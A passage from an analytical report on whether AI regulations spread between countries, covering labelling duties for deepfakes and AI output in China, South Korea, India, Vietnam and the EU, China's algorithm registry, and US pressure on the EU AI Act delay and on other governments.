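similarity = 100 × (*A* · *B*) ÷ (|*A*| × |*B*|)

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) compared AI policy texts with a list of subjects, using a scale on which identical directions score 100. Most pairs scored between 40 and 65. A policy on building secure systems scored 64.1 against "cybersecurity provisions", an obvious match, and 54.6 against "human oversight and accountability", a looser one. The gap is only about ten points, and the paper acknowledges that the software may compress the scores, so a score of 60 for two laws would be weak evidence of copying.

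### Labels on generated content

China required labels on deepfakes from 2020. The EU, South Korea, Vietnam and India now have binding labelling duties too.

| | China | South Korea | India | Vietnam | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current duty applies from | 1 September 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 1 March 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Visible label | where output could mislead, with a set minimum size | on realistic output | on synthetic audio, images and video | on realistic output | on deepfakes and some public-interest text |
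| Mark for software | required | one way of labelling ordinary output | required where feasible | audio, images and video | audio, images, video and text |
| Platforms must check uploads | yes | no | large platforms | no | no |
| Lighter rule for art | no | yes | no | yes | yes |

There is a strong case that Korea and Vietnam copied a deepfake rule from the EU. All three laws let artists disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the display or enjoyment of the work, and drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase three times by chance. The EU published it first, in July 2024. Korea's act also makes labels mandatory for certain uses of generative AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, and requires companies to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, according to Digital Today.

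India has no general AI law. Its electronics ministry added labelling requirements to its existing rules for internet platforms, publishing a draft in October 2025 and the final text in February 2026. A large platform must ask users whether a post is synthetic, check their answers with software, and display a label. China's 2025 measures similarly combine a user's declaration with a check by the platform, and they took effect seven weeks before the Indian draft appeared.

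The numbers do not match, however. For a picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,500 high, China requires characters at least 50 pixels tall. The Indian draft wanted a label covering a tenth of the area:

0.10 × 1,000 × 1,500 = 150,000 square pixels, or a strip 150 pixels high across the whole picture

India dropped that minimum from the final rules after companies objected. The rules also have a good domestic explanation, since a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry in November 2023 and ministers promised rules within weeks. Anyone who wants labels to survive an upload will conclude that platforms must look for them. Without evidence that Indian officials studied the Chinese measures, the better explanation is that the two countries reacted separately to the same problem.

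The evidence for copying between China and the EU is weaker still. The Commission proposed mandatory disclosure of deepfakes in April 2021, after China's first labelling duty, but its proposal placed the duty on the person using the system and imposed none on platforms. The EU added a requirement for machine-readable marks during the 2023 negotiations. China's deep synthesis rules already required such marks, but the voluntary American commitments of that July also called for them, and the large AI companies were by then developing their own watermarks.

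### Has anyone copied China's registry?

There is no well-documented case of another government adopting China's registry of private companies' algorithms. The registry's most distinctive feature is that companies must file if their service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The EU has a database of high-risk systems, and Kazakhstan's agencies publish lists of "trusted" high-risk ones, but neither uses this criterion. Few analysts read every country's ministerial orders, so a copy could exist unnoticed.

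Vietnam comes closest to copying China's filing requirement. Providers must classify their own systems and notify the science ministry of medium- and high-risk ones before launch, through a portal that will also disclose information to the public. The medium tier covers systems that people might mistake for a human, so providers of most chatbots would have to file, as they do in China. But that criterion is the EU's, and the state news agency named the EU, South Korea and Japan as models without mentioning China. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that China's rules might spread to countries with similar regulatory goals, and Vietnam, another one-party communist state, was an obvious candidate. Its ban on falsified content that threatens national security or public order fits that idea better than its portal does.

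Registers of the government's own algorithms, like New York City's directory, have spread much further than the Chinese system. They require less power over companies, because the government describes only the algorithms it uses itself.

### Copying in the other direction

Since January 2025 the US government has argued that strict AI rules cost countries investment and growth. Vice President JD Vance made that case to European leaders in Paris in February 2025, and the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on liability for AI the same week. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering a delay to parts of the AI Act under pressure from large technology companies and the Trump administration. Days after the Commission proposed the delay, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered lower steel tariffs if the EU softened its digital rules. Either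 competition or coercion could explain the EU's response.

But the EU also had its own reasons for amending the Act. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had criticised the burden of its technology rules in September 2024, before Trump's election. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards were late regardless of who was US president. The official reasons for the amendment also concern how the Act works. For example, the amending regulation narrows the definition of a "safety component" because the old one risked classing too many products as high-risk.

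The EU's choice of which rules to delay is the strongest evidence against American pressure as the main cause. The rules on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, started on time, while the postponed duties fall heavily on European makers of machines, medical devices and office software. A Commission yielding mainly to Washington would have delayed the rules on general-purpose models instead. American pressure probably made the delay easier to propose, but European industry and the missing standards explain which duties were postponed.

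Elsewhere the pattern is mixed. Canada's AI minister said in 2025 that the country would stop concentrating on warnings and regulation, and The Guardian reported that British ministers had delayed an AI bill to stay close to the Trump administration. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), does not currently apply outside the country. Japan had preferred voluntary rules for years, so American influence is not needed to explain its choice. In South Korea, the Washington think tank ITIF urged lawmakers to narrow the act's definition of an AI system, but the act's long grace period also answered complaints from Korean start-ups.

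Vietnam and Kazakhstan passed their laws, and India its labelling rules, while the US was arguing most loudly against regulation. Brazil faced more pressure than any of them. In July 2025 the US opened a trade investigation that covered Brazil's digital policies, and imposed high tariffs on Brazilian goods. Brazil's AI bill has since stalled, but the reasons on record are the unfinished talks between the two chambers and the election.
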